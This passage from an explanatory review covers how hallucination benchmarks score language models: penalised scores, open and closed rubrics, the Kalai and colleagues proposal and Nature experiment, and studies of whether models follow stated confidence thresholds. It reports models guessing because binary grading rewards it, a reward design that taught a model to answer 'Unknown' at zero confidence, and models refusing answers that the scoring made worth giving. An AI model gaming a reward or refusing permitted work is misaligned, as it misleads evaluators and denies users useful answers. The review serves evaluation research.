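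The formula gives BAS when $w(t)=1$ and $R$ when $w(t)=2(1-t)$. Tan and colleagues also proved a converse, that every reward with these properties is a weighted average of penalised scores, apart from constants added for right and wrong answers. Every such score therefore weights the penalties, and the weights can be found from its formula.

The result extends a 1989 theorem by Mark Schervish, restated in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates. Under the theorem, every sufficiently regular proper score for forecasts of yes-or-no events is a weighted average of losses from decisions at different thresholds. On Terven and colleagues' scale, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally; the logarithmic score has weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is very large near both 0 and 1; and BAS has weight 1/(1 − t), which is large only near 1. BAS therefore penalizes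 overstatement more than understatement. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.9 lowers the expected BAS by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Either misstatement lowers the expected $R$ by 0.04.

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards from across this family. Rewards that punished overstatement more generally produced less overconfident models. But training worked better with some rewards than others. On the easier questions in one set of hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 51% right after training with $R$ and 33% after training with the BAS formula, although in theory neither reward encourages wrong answers. Doubling the Brier term in $R$ takes the reward outside the family, and the same model trained with it got almost none right. In some runs with rewards outside the family, the model learned to write "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

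### One use or many

A weighted average makes sense when a model will serve people with different tolerances for error. Flores and colleagues recommend one whenever the threshold is uncertain and each decision stands alone. An average also doesn't depend on a single threshold, whereas a single penalty can by chance miss much of a model's overconfidence, as λ = 9 did in the earlier example.

However, in 2017 Assel and colleagues argued that the Brier score, which averages over thresholds, gives weight to some that no doctor would consider. Only a narrow range is relevant to a decision such as whether to take a lymph node biopsy. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and propose averaging over that range alone, for example from 5% to 20%.

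Restricting the range of thresholds can change which model scores higher. If models A and B both state their true confidences, A's BAS over all thresholds is 0.32 and B's is 0.36. Averaged only over thresholds from 0.75 to 0.9, the penalised score is 0.15 for A and 0.04 for B. A hospital that would never accept an answer with less than a 75% chance of being right should therefore choose A, even though B scores higher over all thresholds. A range that stops at 0.9 also needs no cap on confidence, because an error loses at most 9 points.

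The weights don't always matter this much. Wu and colleagues recalculated BAS for three models with weights of $2t$ and $3t^2$, which emphasise strict thresholds. DeepSeek-R1's score on SimpleQA fell from −0.48 to −0.79 with the first and −0.93 with the second, but the order of the three models stayed the same on every test. A model that leads at every threshold will rank first under any weighting. The choice of weights matters when different models lead at different thresholds, and an average then doesn't show the penalty at which the lead changes.

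### What the averages leave out

All these scores assume that every wrong answer on a test does equal harm. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, drop this assumption. They gave each of 15,000 questions its own cost for an error, $L$, by having language models judge, from sets of four questions, which failure would do the most harm and which the least. Refusing a question that has an answer also has a cost, $C$, because the user then has to look for help elsewhere. A model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

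$$\frac{L-C}{1+L}.$$

With $L=5$, the threshold is 83% if refusing loses no points and 50% if it loses 2 points, as in the researchers' main results. Their UtilityAUC averages the resulting points over coverage and rescales them so that the best possible ordering gets 1. A mistake about a drug dose and one about a film affect AURC equally if both have the same place in the order.

Half of the questions had no proper answer, and refusing those earned a point. Among 20 models, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.82. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73. It answered more of the answerable questions correctly than Gemini (75% against 62%) but refused fewer of the unanswerable ones (62% against 92%). The ranking therefore reflects the large share of unanswerable questions and the penalty chosen for refusing. Lei and colleagues state these choices, so readers can try others.

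Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects for a different reason: penalties depend only on the answer given, not on how the model spreads probability over the alternatives. Suppose the right option on a multiple-choice question is C, and two models both give C a probability of 40%. One puts 59% on the wrong options and 1% on "I don't know". The other puts 21% on the wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Both would choose C and earn full marks under any penalty, even though the first puts much more probability on wrong options.

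Burns's Distributional Correctness Score separates them:

$$(p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}})\times(1-p_{\text{don't know}}).$$

The first model gets −0.19 and the second 0.12. In a test of six models on 12 existing benchmarks, every model scored below zero on half of the benchmarks. The highest score was 0.19, on a benchmark where the same model was 67.8% accurate.

The score contains a penalty too. In the general form, Burns multiplies the two probabilities in the first bracket by adjustable factors. If the factor is 1 for right answers and λ for wrong ones, a model should put all its probability on one option only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). By default, λ = 1.

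The score also rewards a model for overstating its confidence. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance of being right to one option and 40% to the other. Reporting those probabilities has an expected score of 0.04, while putting everything on the likelier option has 0.20. Burns designed the score to encourage trustworthy behaviour, not to elicit accurate probabilities, and it can show how a model spreads probability across the options if the model hasn't been trained on it. Training on it would reward putting all the probability on one option or on "I don't know", which would eliminate the spread the score is meant to measure.

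## What changes when the penalty is stated in the question?

An average over penalties suits people who don't know which penalty to use. Another option is to choose one and tell the model what it is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed this in a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues published a revised version with an experiment in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that language models hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods with confidence) partly because most tests reward guessing, and that the remedy is to change how the best-known tests are scored. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

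### Binary grading never rewards abstaining

Grading is binary if every response earns either 1 or 0 and every abstention earns 0. Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is then never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. Suppose a question has $m$ possible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them. Let $p_i$ be the probability, given what the model knows, that the grader accepts answer $i$. Then

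$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_m \ge 1,$$

because the probabilities of several events add up to at least the probability that one or more of them happens, which here is 1. The largest $p_i$ is therefore at least $1/m$. Giving that answer has an expected score of at least $1/m$, and abstaining has a score of 0.

The advantage of guessing can be tiny. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the preprint, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday and has a 1-in-365 chance of guessing it. Over thousands of questions, these small advantages add up. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

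The proof assumes that some answer other than an abstention is right. A few tests include questions where this is false. In one question from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model earns the point by declining to choose.

### Ten popular benchmarks

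To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single test of their own. Together they use ten benchmarks:

| What earns credit | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
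| The right option or an exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| An answer equivalent to the reference | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Either of the above, depending on the question | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Following instructions that a program can check | IFEval | None |
| A software patch that passes its tests | SWE-bench | None |
| A language model's mark out of 10 | WildBench | Partial |

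Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its instructions assign scores of 3 or 4 to responses that don't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair responses with problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the review predates AA-Omniscience, which does deduct points for errors. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues explain why this doesn't measure hallucination. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and 100% calibration error if they are all right.

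"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding one more hallucination test would not be enough. It compares hallucination with a model's overuse of "Certainly" to start replies. A single test could discourage that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every test with binary grading, and OpenAI's summary says there are hundreds of traditional accuracy-based tests.

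### The proposed instruction

The preprint suggests adding a sentence to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the scoring rule: a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For $t=0$, the added sentence would instruct the model to make its best guess, as if it were taking an exam. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, also penalises wrong answers and states this in its instructions, as did older versions of the American SAT.

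This preprint, as mentioned earlier, pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The *Nature* version has the correct penalty, 3. The mistake matters if someone copies the prompt, because a model that is 70% sure of its answer would be told to abstain, although answering would gain 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1 points on average.

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can see how the grader treats errors and abstentions. A closed rubric omits this information. Their experiment used a version of the open rubric that gives credit for abstaining, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reused its wording. At a threshold of 0.75, the prompt tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and states that an abstention counts as 75% correct.

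### From one operating point to several

With a closed rubric, a model's answers can't depend on the penalty. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the guide to the *Nature* code, explains that the closed-rubric questions need to be run only once, because the same answers can be rescored at each penalty. The model therefore has the same operating point whatever penalty the grader applies. OpenAI's published guidance for its models doesn't determine where that point should be. As Kalai and colleagues note, it ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, which is consistent with any penalty above zero.

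With an open rubric, the model can move along its risk-coverage curve. The 100-question example shows how much this is worth:

| Points out of 100 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers the first two groups | 35 | 30 | **20** | −10 |
| Always answers the first three groups | 47 | **34** | 8 | −70 |
| Knows the penalty and adjusts | **58** | **34** | **20** | **10** |

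Neither fixed choice does well at every penalty. The preprint concludes that if the threshold is unstated, no single model will be best in general unless it is always correct, but that if the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold.

Stating the penalty may make the ranking of models consistent across penalties, but doesn't guarantee it. Models A and B from the earlier comparison would still swap places at a penalty of 1.5, even if both were told the penalty and responded perfectly, because their curves cross. Stating the penalty lets a model correct a badly placed threshold, but it can't make one model's curve lie entirely below another's.

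Asking the same questions at several stated penalties also gives several points on each model's risk-coverage curve instead of one. Of the two small OpenAI models from the earlier section, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions without a rubric, and o4-mini had the higher accuracy. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered 98.5% and had the higher accuracy, at 21.8% against 20.2% for o4-mini. The instruction hardly affected o4-mini because it had already been answering nearly everything.

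GPT-5-mini's two points give an estimate of the slope of its curve between them. Coverage rose by 61.7 percentage points, of which 5.8 were right answers and 55.9 were wrong ones. About 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without a rubric. Those extra answers are worth giving only if the penalty is below about 0.10. (This assumes that the new prompt mainly changed which questions the model answered, and not what it answered.)

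Testing a model at four penalties gives at most four risk-coverage points, and they lie on the model's best available curve only if it chooses well which questions to skip. Still, comparing the points shows directly how many right answers the model gives up for each wrong answer it avoids. With a single penalty, measuring this would require a confidence score for every question.

### Behavioral calibration

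A model has what the preprint calls "behavioral calibration" if, at every stated threshold, it answers the questions on which its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains on the rest. The preprint's sentence introducing the idea reverses this condition, with the model abstaining when its chance of being right is *greater* than the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by co-author Vempala (2025), gives the intended version, in which the model should say "I don't know" if its confidence is below the threshold, and the threshold can change with the context.

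Behavioral calibration is judged by what a model does, so unlike ordinary calibration, it doesn't require the model to report a probability. It also avoids a problem with reading confidence from a model's word probabilities. An answer can be phrased in so many ways that the probability of any one phrasing may be small even when the model's confidence in the answer is high.

Under the preprint's definition, the model should give the most useful response in which it is at least $t$ confident, so it can give a partial answer instead of abstaining. Suppose a model is 30% sure of someone's exact birthday but 90% sure that it is in autumn. At a threshold of 0.75, "sometime in autumn" would be the right response. SimpleQA gives no credit for this, because it grades such incomplete answers as not attempted.

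Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for behavioral calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. One way is to look at the answers a model gives at one threshold but withholds at the next. If it answers a question at $t=0.5$ and abstains at $t=0.75$, its chance of being right should be between 50% and 75%, so between 50% and 75% of such answers should be right. In the 100-question example, these answers form the third group, and 60% of them are right.

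Checking only the average accuracy at each threshold is a weaker test. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) defines success this way, so if the prompt specifies a target of 75%, at least 75% of the answers given should be right. As the 100-question example showed, a model can add unlikely answers to safe ones and still meet such a target, yet score almost nothing at λ = 3. He and colleagues do train their models with a reward that favours the stricter rule for individual answers.

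### The *Nature* experiment

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They chose a simple consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

In February 2026, the researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check. (The guide to the code lists GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5.) They used a closed rubric and then open rubrics with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. GPT-4.1 graded the responses. The paper gives these scores for the two lower penalties, shown here in points per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it:

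| Model | Closed, λ = 0 | Closed, λ = 1 | Open, λ = 0 | Open, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

With a closed rubric and no penalty, which is how most tests work, the check lowers the four models' accuracy by 10, 7, 13 and 3 points. A developer judged on accuracy would reject it. But the check removes many more wrong answers than right ones. For GPT-5, it removes 7 points of right answers and about 30 of wrong ones, so it raises the score once the penalty exceeds roughly 0.23. The threshold is about 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.4 for Grok 4 and 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro.

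With an open rubric, the check raises every model's score at all four penalties. At λ = 1, the gains are 9, 12, 4 and 3 points. At λ = 0, they are only 1 or 2 points and come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so a prompt that asks the model to choose the better of its two responses replaces the consistency judgment. The check therefore helps at every penalty only if this prompt counts as part of it.

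If the grader applies a penalty of 1, the check raises scores by 9, 23, 19 and 7 points even under a closed rubric, where the model isn't told the penalty. Under an open rubric, the check also no longer lowers accuracy, because the method can use the stated penalty to determine when to guess.

Stating the rubric also raises scores without any check. At λ = 1, it raises Gemini 3 Pro's score by 3 points, GPT-5's by 13, Grok 4's by 20 and Claude Opus 4.5's by 7. Grok 4 gained about as much from the added instruction as from the consistency check under a closed rubric, with much less compute, while GPT-5 gained more from the check.

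The instruction also changes the ranking. With a closed rubric and a penalty of 1, Claude Opus 4.5 comes second, GPT-5 third and Grok 4 last. When the prompt states the same penalty, Grok 4 comes second and Claude Opus 4.5 last. Claude's advantage came from abstaining more by default, and it disappeared once the prompt gave the other two models a reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since they used default settings and didn't equalise costs, but the change in order illustrates how a closed rubric mixes a model's ability with its default behaviour. Accuracy mixes the two as well. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 and Grok 4 by 12 points without a rubric and by only 3 or 4 when the prompt told all three to guess.

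At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. By the break-even rule, fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at λ = 3 were right, and fewer than 90% at λ = 9. Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, models abstained more as the threshold rose. The models still didn't abstain enough, which the researchers call strong overconfidence, though the same scores could come from a model that estimates its chances well but fails to compare them with the threshold.

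### Users rarely state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics have better ecological validity, meaning they are closer to how people use the models. Hardly anyone includes a scoring rule when asking a chatbot a question. A high score on an open-rubric test might therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary conversation.

There are partial answers to this. The preprint allows the threshold to go in the system message, the standing instructions a company writes for a model before any user arrives. A hospital could set 95% there once, and doctors would never need to mention it. Kalai and colleagues also compare models with students, who guess more in exams than in everyday life because they know which situation they are in. They argue that models are currently always in exam mode. If tests announced when guessing was welcome, a developer could train a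 model to guess in those tests and be careful elsewhere without losing points.

Stating the penalty in the question removes a reason to guess in ordinary use without supplying a reason to abstain. A model could get the best possible score at every stated penalty and still answer everything when the prompt mentions none. The developer would have to decide separately how the model should behave without a stated penalty, and an open-rubric test wouldn't check that behavior. The *Nature* experiment can't settle whether good behavior under stated penalties carries over to prompts without them, since it trained no models and measured only their performance on SimpleQA.

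*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes an experiment that trained OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, to abstain according to stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when the prompt included a line asking for a short reply. If a request for brevity can undo abstention learned from a rubric, removing the rubric may undo it too.

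### Different questions, different harms

As the elevator example showed, the right penalty depends on the question, so one fixed threshold for a whole test can't suit every question. Kalai and colleagues reply that matching the penalty to real harms is impractical, because it would depend on the problem, the application and the users, and developers would never agree on it. They don't need to agree if the question states the threshold. The test is then fair to every model even when the threshold is arbitrary or random, just as an exam can be fair even if its marking scheme doesn't reflect the consequences of a mistake at work.

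An open rubric states how serious an error is, so it can't test whether the model would have worked this out for itself. A closed-rubric test could do so by using a different penalty for each question, as UtilityBench does, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this. Someone then has to assess how harmful an error on each question would be. The two designs measure different skills, and a model for general use needs both. It has to recognise which questions call for more certainty and then apply a stricter threshold to them.

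Kalai and colleagues also accept that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude. These categories don't cover hedges such as "I would guess", answers that mix true and false statements, or questions back to the user. They defend the scheme as an improvement on tests that score answers only as right or wrong. For a long response, such as a biography, they suggest it would be natural to count the falsehoods instead of treating the whole text as one error.

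### The cost in unanswered questions

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would make chatbots worse to use.

In the *Nature* experiment, the consistency check under a closed rubric cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of all questions to 9%, but raised the share left unanswered from about 1% to 30%. Few people would enjoy a chatbot that declined nearly a third of their questions. The share would be lower in everyday use, however, because SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard.

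Xing's objection applies to a product with a high threshold, which the proposal doesn't require. A company could test its model at several thresholds and then choose a low one for casual questions. But if users prefer a confident guess, companies will have a commercial reason to keep the threshold low, and changing the tests won't remove that reason.

### Early adopters

Research groups were the first to put the penalty in the question. Terven and colleagues give the model a requested threshold with each short factual question and score the response by that threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) combines a penalty with credit for abstaining. One of its prompts lists 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right, it should then answer when $p-(1-p) > 0.4$, which means when $p$ is above 70%.

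He et al. come closest to the preprint's proposal to state a target in existing tests. They ran their models at ten targets, from 0 to 0.9, on eight established benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are among the ten benchmarks in the review. SWE-bench, the preprint's example of a mainstream test to change, is not one of the eight.

These are researchers' own versions of the tests, and public scoreboards have changed less. *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* in Inspect Evals, a collection of tests maintained by the UK government, reports the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted answers and the F-score, but no penalised score. Epoch AI tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty, which is an open rubric, but only at λ = 0. Artificial Analysis deducts a point for each error but doesn't tell the model the size of the penalty. For that penalty, the *Nature* paper suggests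 telling the model that correct answers receive 1 point and incorrect ones −1, so it should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be correct.

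## Do models answer at the threshold they are given?

Stating the penalty helps only if the model acts on it. Without special training, many models answer about as many questions when told that a wrong answer loses 100 points as when told it loses one. Training can teach a model to respond to the threshold, although an early attempt failed. A badly designed reward can also teach the model to refuse every question.

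### Ranking, calibration and the decision itself

A model may miss the threshold because its confidence ranks its answers poorly. It may rank them well but be miscalibrated, so that it compares the wrong number with the threshold. Or its confidence may be accurate but not govern whether it answers. In the 100-question example, with a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 75%, these failures have the following effects:

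| Confidence | Decision | Questions answered | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Follows the threshold | 40 | 20 |
| Inflated | Follows the threshold | 100 | −68 |
| Accurate | Ignores the threshold | 100 | −68 |
| 0.58 for every answer | Follows the threshold | 0 | 0 |

Only poor ranking, in the last row, changes the risk-coverage curve. A model that inflates its confidence or ignores it has the same curve but sits at the far right of it. Both mistakes lead to the same 100 answers and therefore the same score. To distinguish them, a researcher can ask for the model's confidence and have a program apply the threshold. This recovers the lost points if the confidence was accurate, but none if it was inflated.

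A model that ignores its confidence when choosing which questions to skip can also end up above its own curve. If it answered a random 40 of the 100 questions, it would get about 23 right and 17 wrong on average, for a score of −27.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The prompt gave a penalty between 0.1 and 100, but the model had to work out the threshold itself and state its confidence. The researchers then checked how often each decision was the best one for that confidence.

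Abstention and stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. The table gives results for five of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91%. The researchers divided each score by 1 + λ, and abstaining on everything scores 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score | Score if a program applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
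| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |

GPT-5 nano lost nearly all its points by answering when its stated confidence was too low to justify an answer. That confidence rarely exceeded 91%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions matched its stated confidence best, but it was so overconfident that following that confidence exactly would still have scored −0.46. Agreement between confidence and decisions is therefore no evidence that the decisions are good, since a model that always reports certainty and always answers would show perfect agreement.

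Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy averaged over all coverage levels, 0.53 against 0.18 for GPT-5 nano, so its risk-coverage curve was lower on average. But it scored worse than GPT-5 nano when a program applied the threshold, because its inflated confidence let too many answers through and put it at the wrong point on its curve. GPT-5 nano scored almost exactly zero, as a model would by abstaining on nearly everything, so its score is little evidence about its ranking.

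On GSM8K, GPT-5 nano was instead underconfident. It was right about 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 0.81, so applying the threshold to its confidence slightly lowered its score. Adding an instruction to use confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference on any of the three tests.

### Splitting the decision into steps

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) looked for the step at which models fail when deciding whether to answer. They gave six models four-option multiple-choice questions and told them the points for each outcome. In an extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always at least as good as answering. On GPQA, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions.

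The researchers then replaced the questions with a pure gamble that had one winning option in four. Under the same scoring, the models refused the gamble 93% to 99% of the time. They could compare a gain with a loss when that was the whole task, but mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a question and judge their own answer.

To help the models, the researchers split the task into three prompts, which asked for an answer, an estimate of the chance that it was right, and a decision on whether to give it. The average scores below are in points per question. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −8, so the threshold is 89%.

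| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Scoring rule stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| All three steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the rule barely helped, but separating the steps recovered much of the loss. Models that reason at length before answering also needed the steps separated. On GPQA, the separation raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. It also made models much more likely to calculate the expected score. One model that didn't calculate it declined to give an answer it was 95% sure of because losing 8 points seemed too serious, although answering would have gained 0.55 points on average.

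The remaining losses came partly from miscalibration. The models gave better-calibrated confidence when the second prompt showed them the letter of their answer but not their reasoning, and this improved the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. Poor ranking may also have contributed, but calibration error doesn't measure it.

The separate prompts lowered scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was small. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, even a blind guess among four options gains points on average, so a model should never refuse. Some models still refused, and the average score on GPQA fell from 0.35 without the rule to 0.30 with the three prompts.

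### Rewarding abstention and asking for humility

*I-CALM* prompts the model to give its confidence, and the prompt includes the points for each outcome and five norms, such as "Treat all topics with respect and humility." If the model abstains, *I-CALM* prompts it a second time for its best guess, which shows whether it withheld a right or wrong answer.

The size of the penalty mattered little here too. The researchers varied the points for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, using prompts without the norms:

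| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold implied | Errors withheld | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 41.8% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 44.5% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 42.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 78% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 should have stopped nearly all the answers, but the model abstained on no more of the questions it would have got wrong than before. A larger reward for abstaining had an effect, but when abstaining earned 40 times as much as a right answer, the model still gave 68% of the right answers it could have given.

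With the norms, and with 0.4 points for abstaining, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions and had a selective risk of 35.5%. That is above the break-even risk of 30% for a 70% threshold, so it earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by abstaining on everything. The other two models in the main test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, also had risks above 30%. When the prompt only told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered 29% of the questions with a risk of 22%, which would have earned 0.45 points per question under the same scoring.

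*I-CALM* tests whether the models chose the right answers to withhold by comparing their decisions with a ranking by stated confidence at the same coverage. GPT-5 mini's decisions were worse than its confidence ranking, with a risk of 35.5% against 32.3%. Gemini's were slightly better (32.2% against 33.0%) and Llama's were clearly better (51.5% against 57.1%). Llama's decisions must therefore have used information that its stated confidence did not reflect.

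The researchers' main evidence that the prompt improves abstention is the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. For GPT-5 mini, this rose from 0.33 without the announced points to 0.44 with the whole prompt. But the measure also changes when a model moves along a fixed curve. In the 100-question example, it is 0.30 at 20% coverage, 0.50 at 60% and 0.35 at 80%, even though the answers and their ranking stay the same. GPT-5 mini's results under the different prompts lie close to a single curve of risk against abstention, so changing the prompt mostly moved the model along the curve and did little to lower it.

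### Naming the threshold directly

Models adjust their behavior more when the prompt includes an explicit threshold and instructions for using it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions. They told the model to judge privately how likely its answer was to be right, then answer only if that probability was above T%, with T ranging from 0 to 100. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and its confidence, measured beforehand, predicted its decisions about as strongly as T did.

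GPT-4o was still much too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of about 46% it was already as likely to abstain as to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* points out that at a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions, though even a blind guess had more than a 10% chance of being right.

The response also depended heavily on wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. In a separate experiment, they shifted Gemma's internal activations in directions associated with high or low confidence, and abstention ranged from 7% to 66.5%. Confidence can therefore affect whether a model answers, even if stating a threshold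 often has little effect.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, barely responded to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, telling a model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A researcher who tested only one threshold could easily have mistaken the jump to 91% for compliance with the threshold.

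A further test told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they didn't have to judge this themselves, and asked whether to give that answer under the stated rule. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the models averaged 0.04. Better calibration could not have helped here, because the models didn't use the probability even when the prompt supplied it.

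### Training with one fixed penalty

If stating the penalty in the prompt isn't enough, a developer can put it into the training reward. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, confirmed that 11 leading models rarely abstained on GSM8K, MedQA or GPQA at stated penalties from 1 to 100. They then trained small models by reinforcement learning, using the penalised score as the reward.

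Training with a fixed λ teaches a model a single threshold. At λ = 10, for example, an answer has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right is above about 91%. The model can learn to be that cautious, but it gets no practice reading a threshold from the prompt because the threshold never changes during training. Changing the operating point therefore requires training another model.

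The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each of several penalties on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Scoring three of these models at each other's penalties gives the following, in points per 100 questions:

| Training penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | **88.6** | 77.2 | −25.4 |
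| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 87.6 | **81.4** | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | **35.4** |

Each model does best at the penalty it trained with. The middle model beats the other two at any penalty between about 0.2 and 7. The most cautious model gives 24.7 points fewer right answers than the middle model and 3.5 points fewer wrong ones, so about 88% of the extra answers it withholds would have been right. This is consistent with the threshold rule, which predicts a share between 50% and 91%.

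Training can also lower the curve. Zhang and colleagues examined TruthRL, a method that trains with a penalty of 1, using Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions. They compared it with a threshold on a confidence score at the same coverage, 72.7%. A strong confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones as well as TruthRL did, but TruthRL had the lower risk because its training made more of the answers right.

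### A random threshold in every prompt

One way to train a single model to answer at any threshold is to vary the threshold during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026, first released in December 2025). For each question, they drew a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt using the wording from "Why Language Models Hallucinate", and scored the answer with the matching penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024.

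The model learned to refuse, but its refusal rate barely changed with the threshold. It therefore refused too often at $t=0$, where it should have answered everything, and remained overconfident at $t=1$. The researchers blamed the mixture of thresholds for making the training signal too noisy to learn from.

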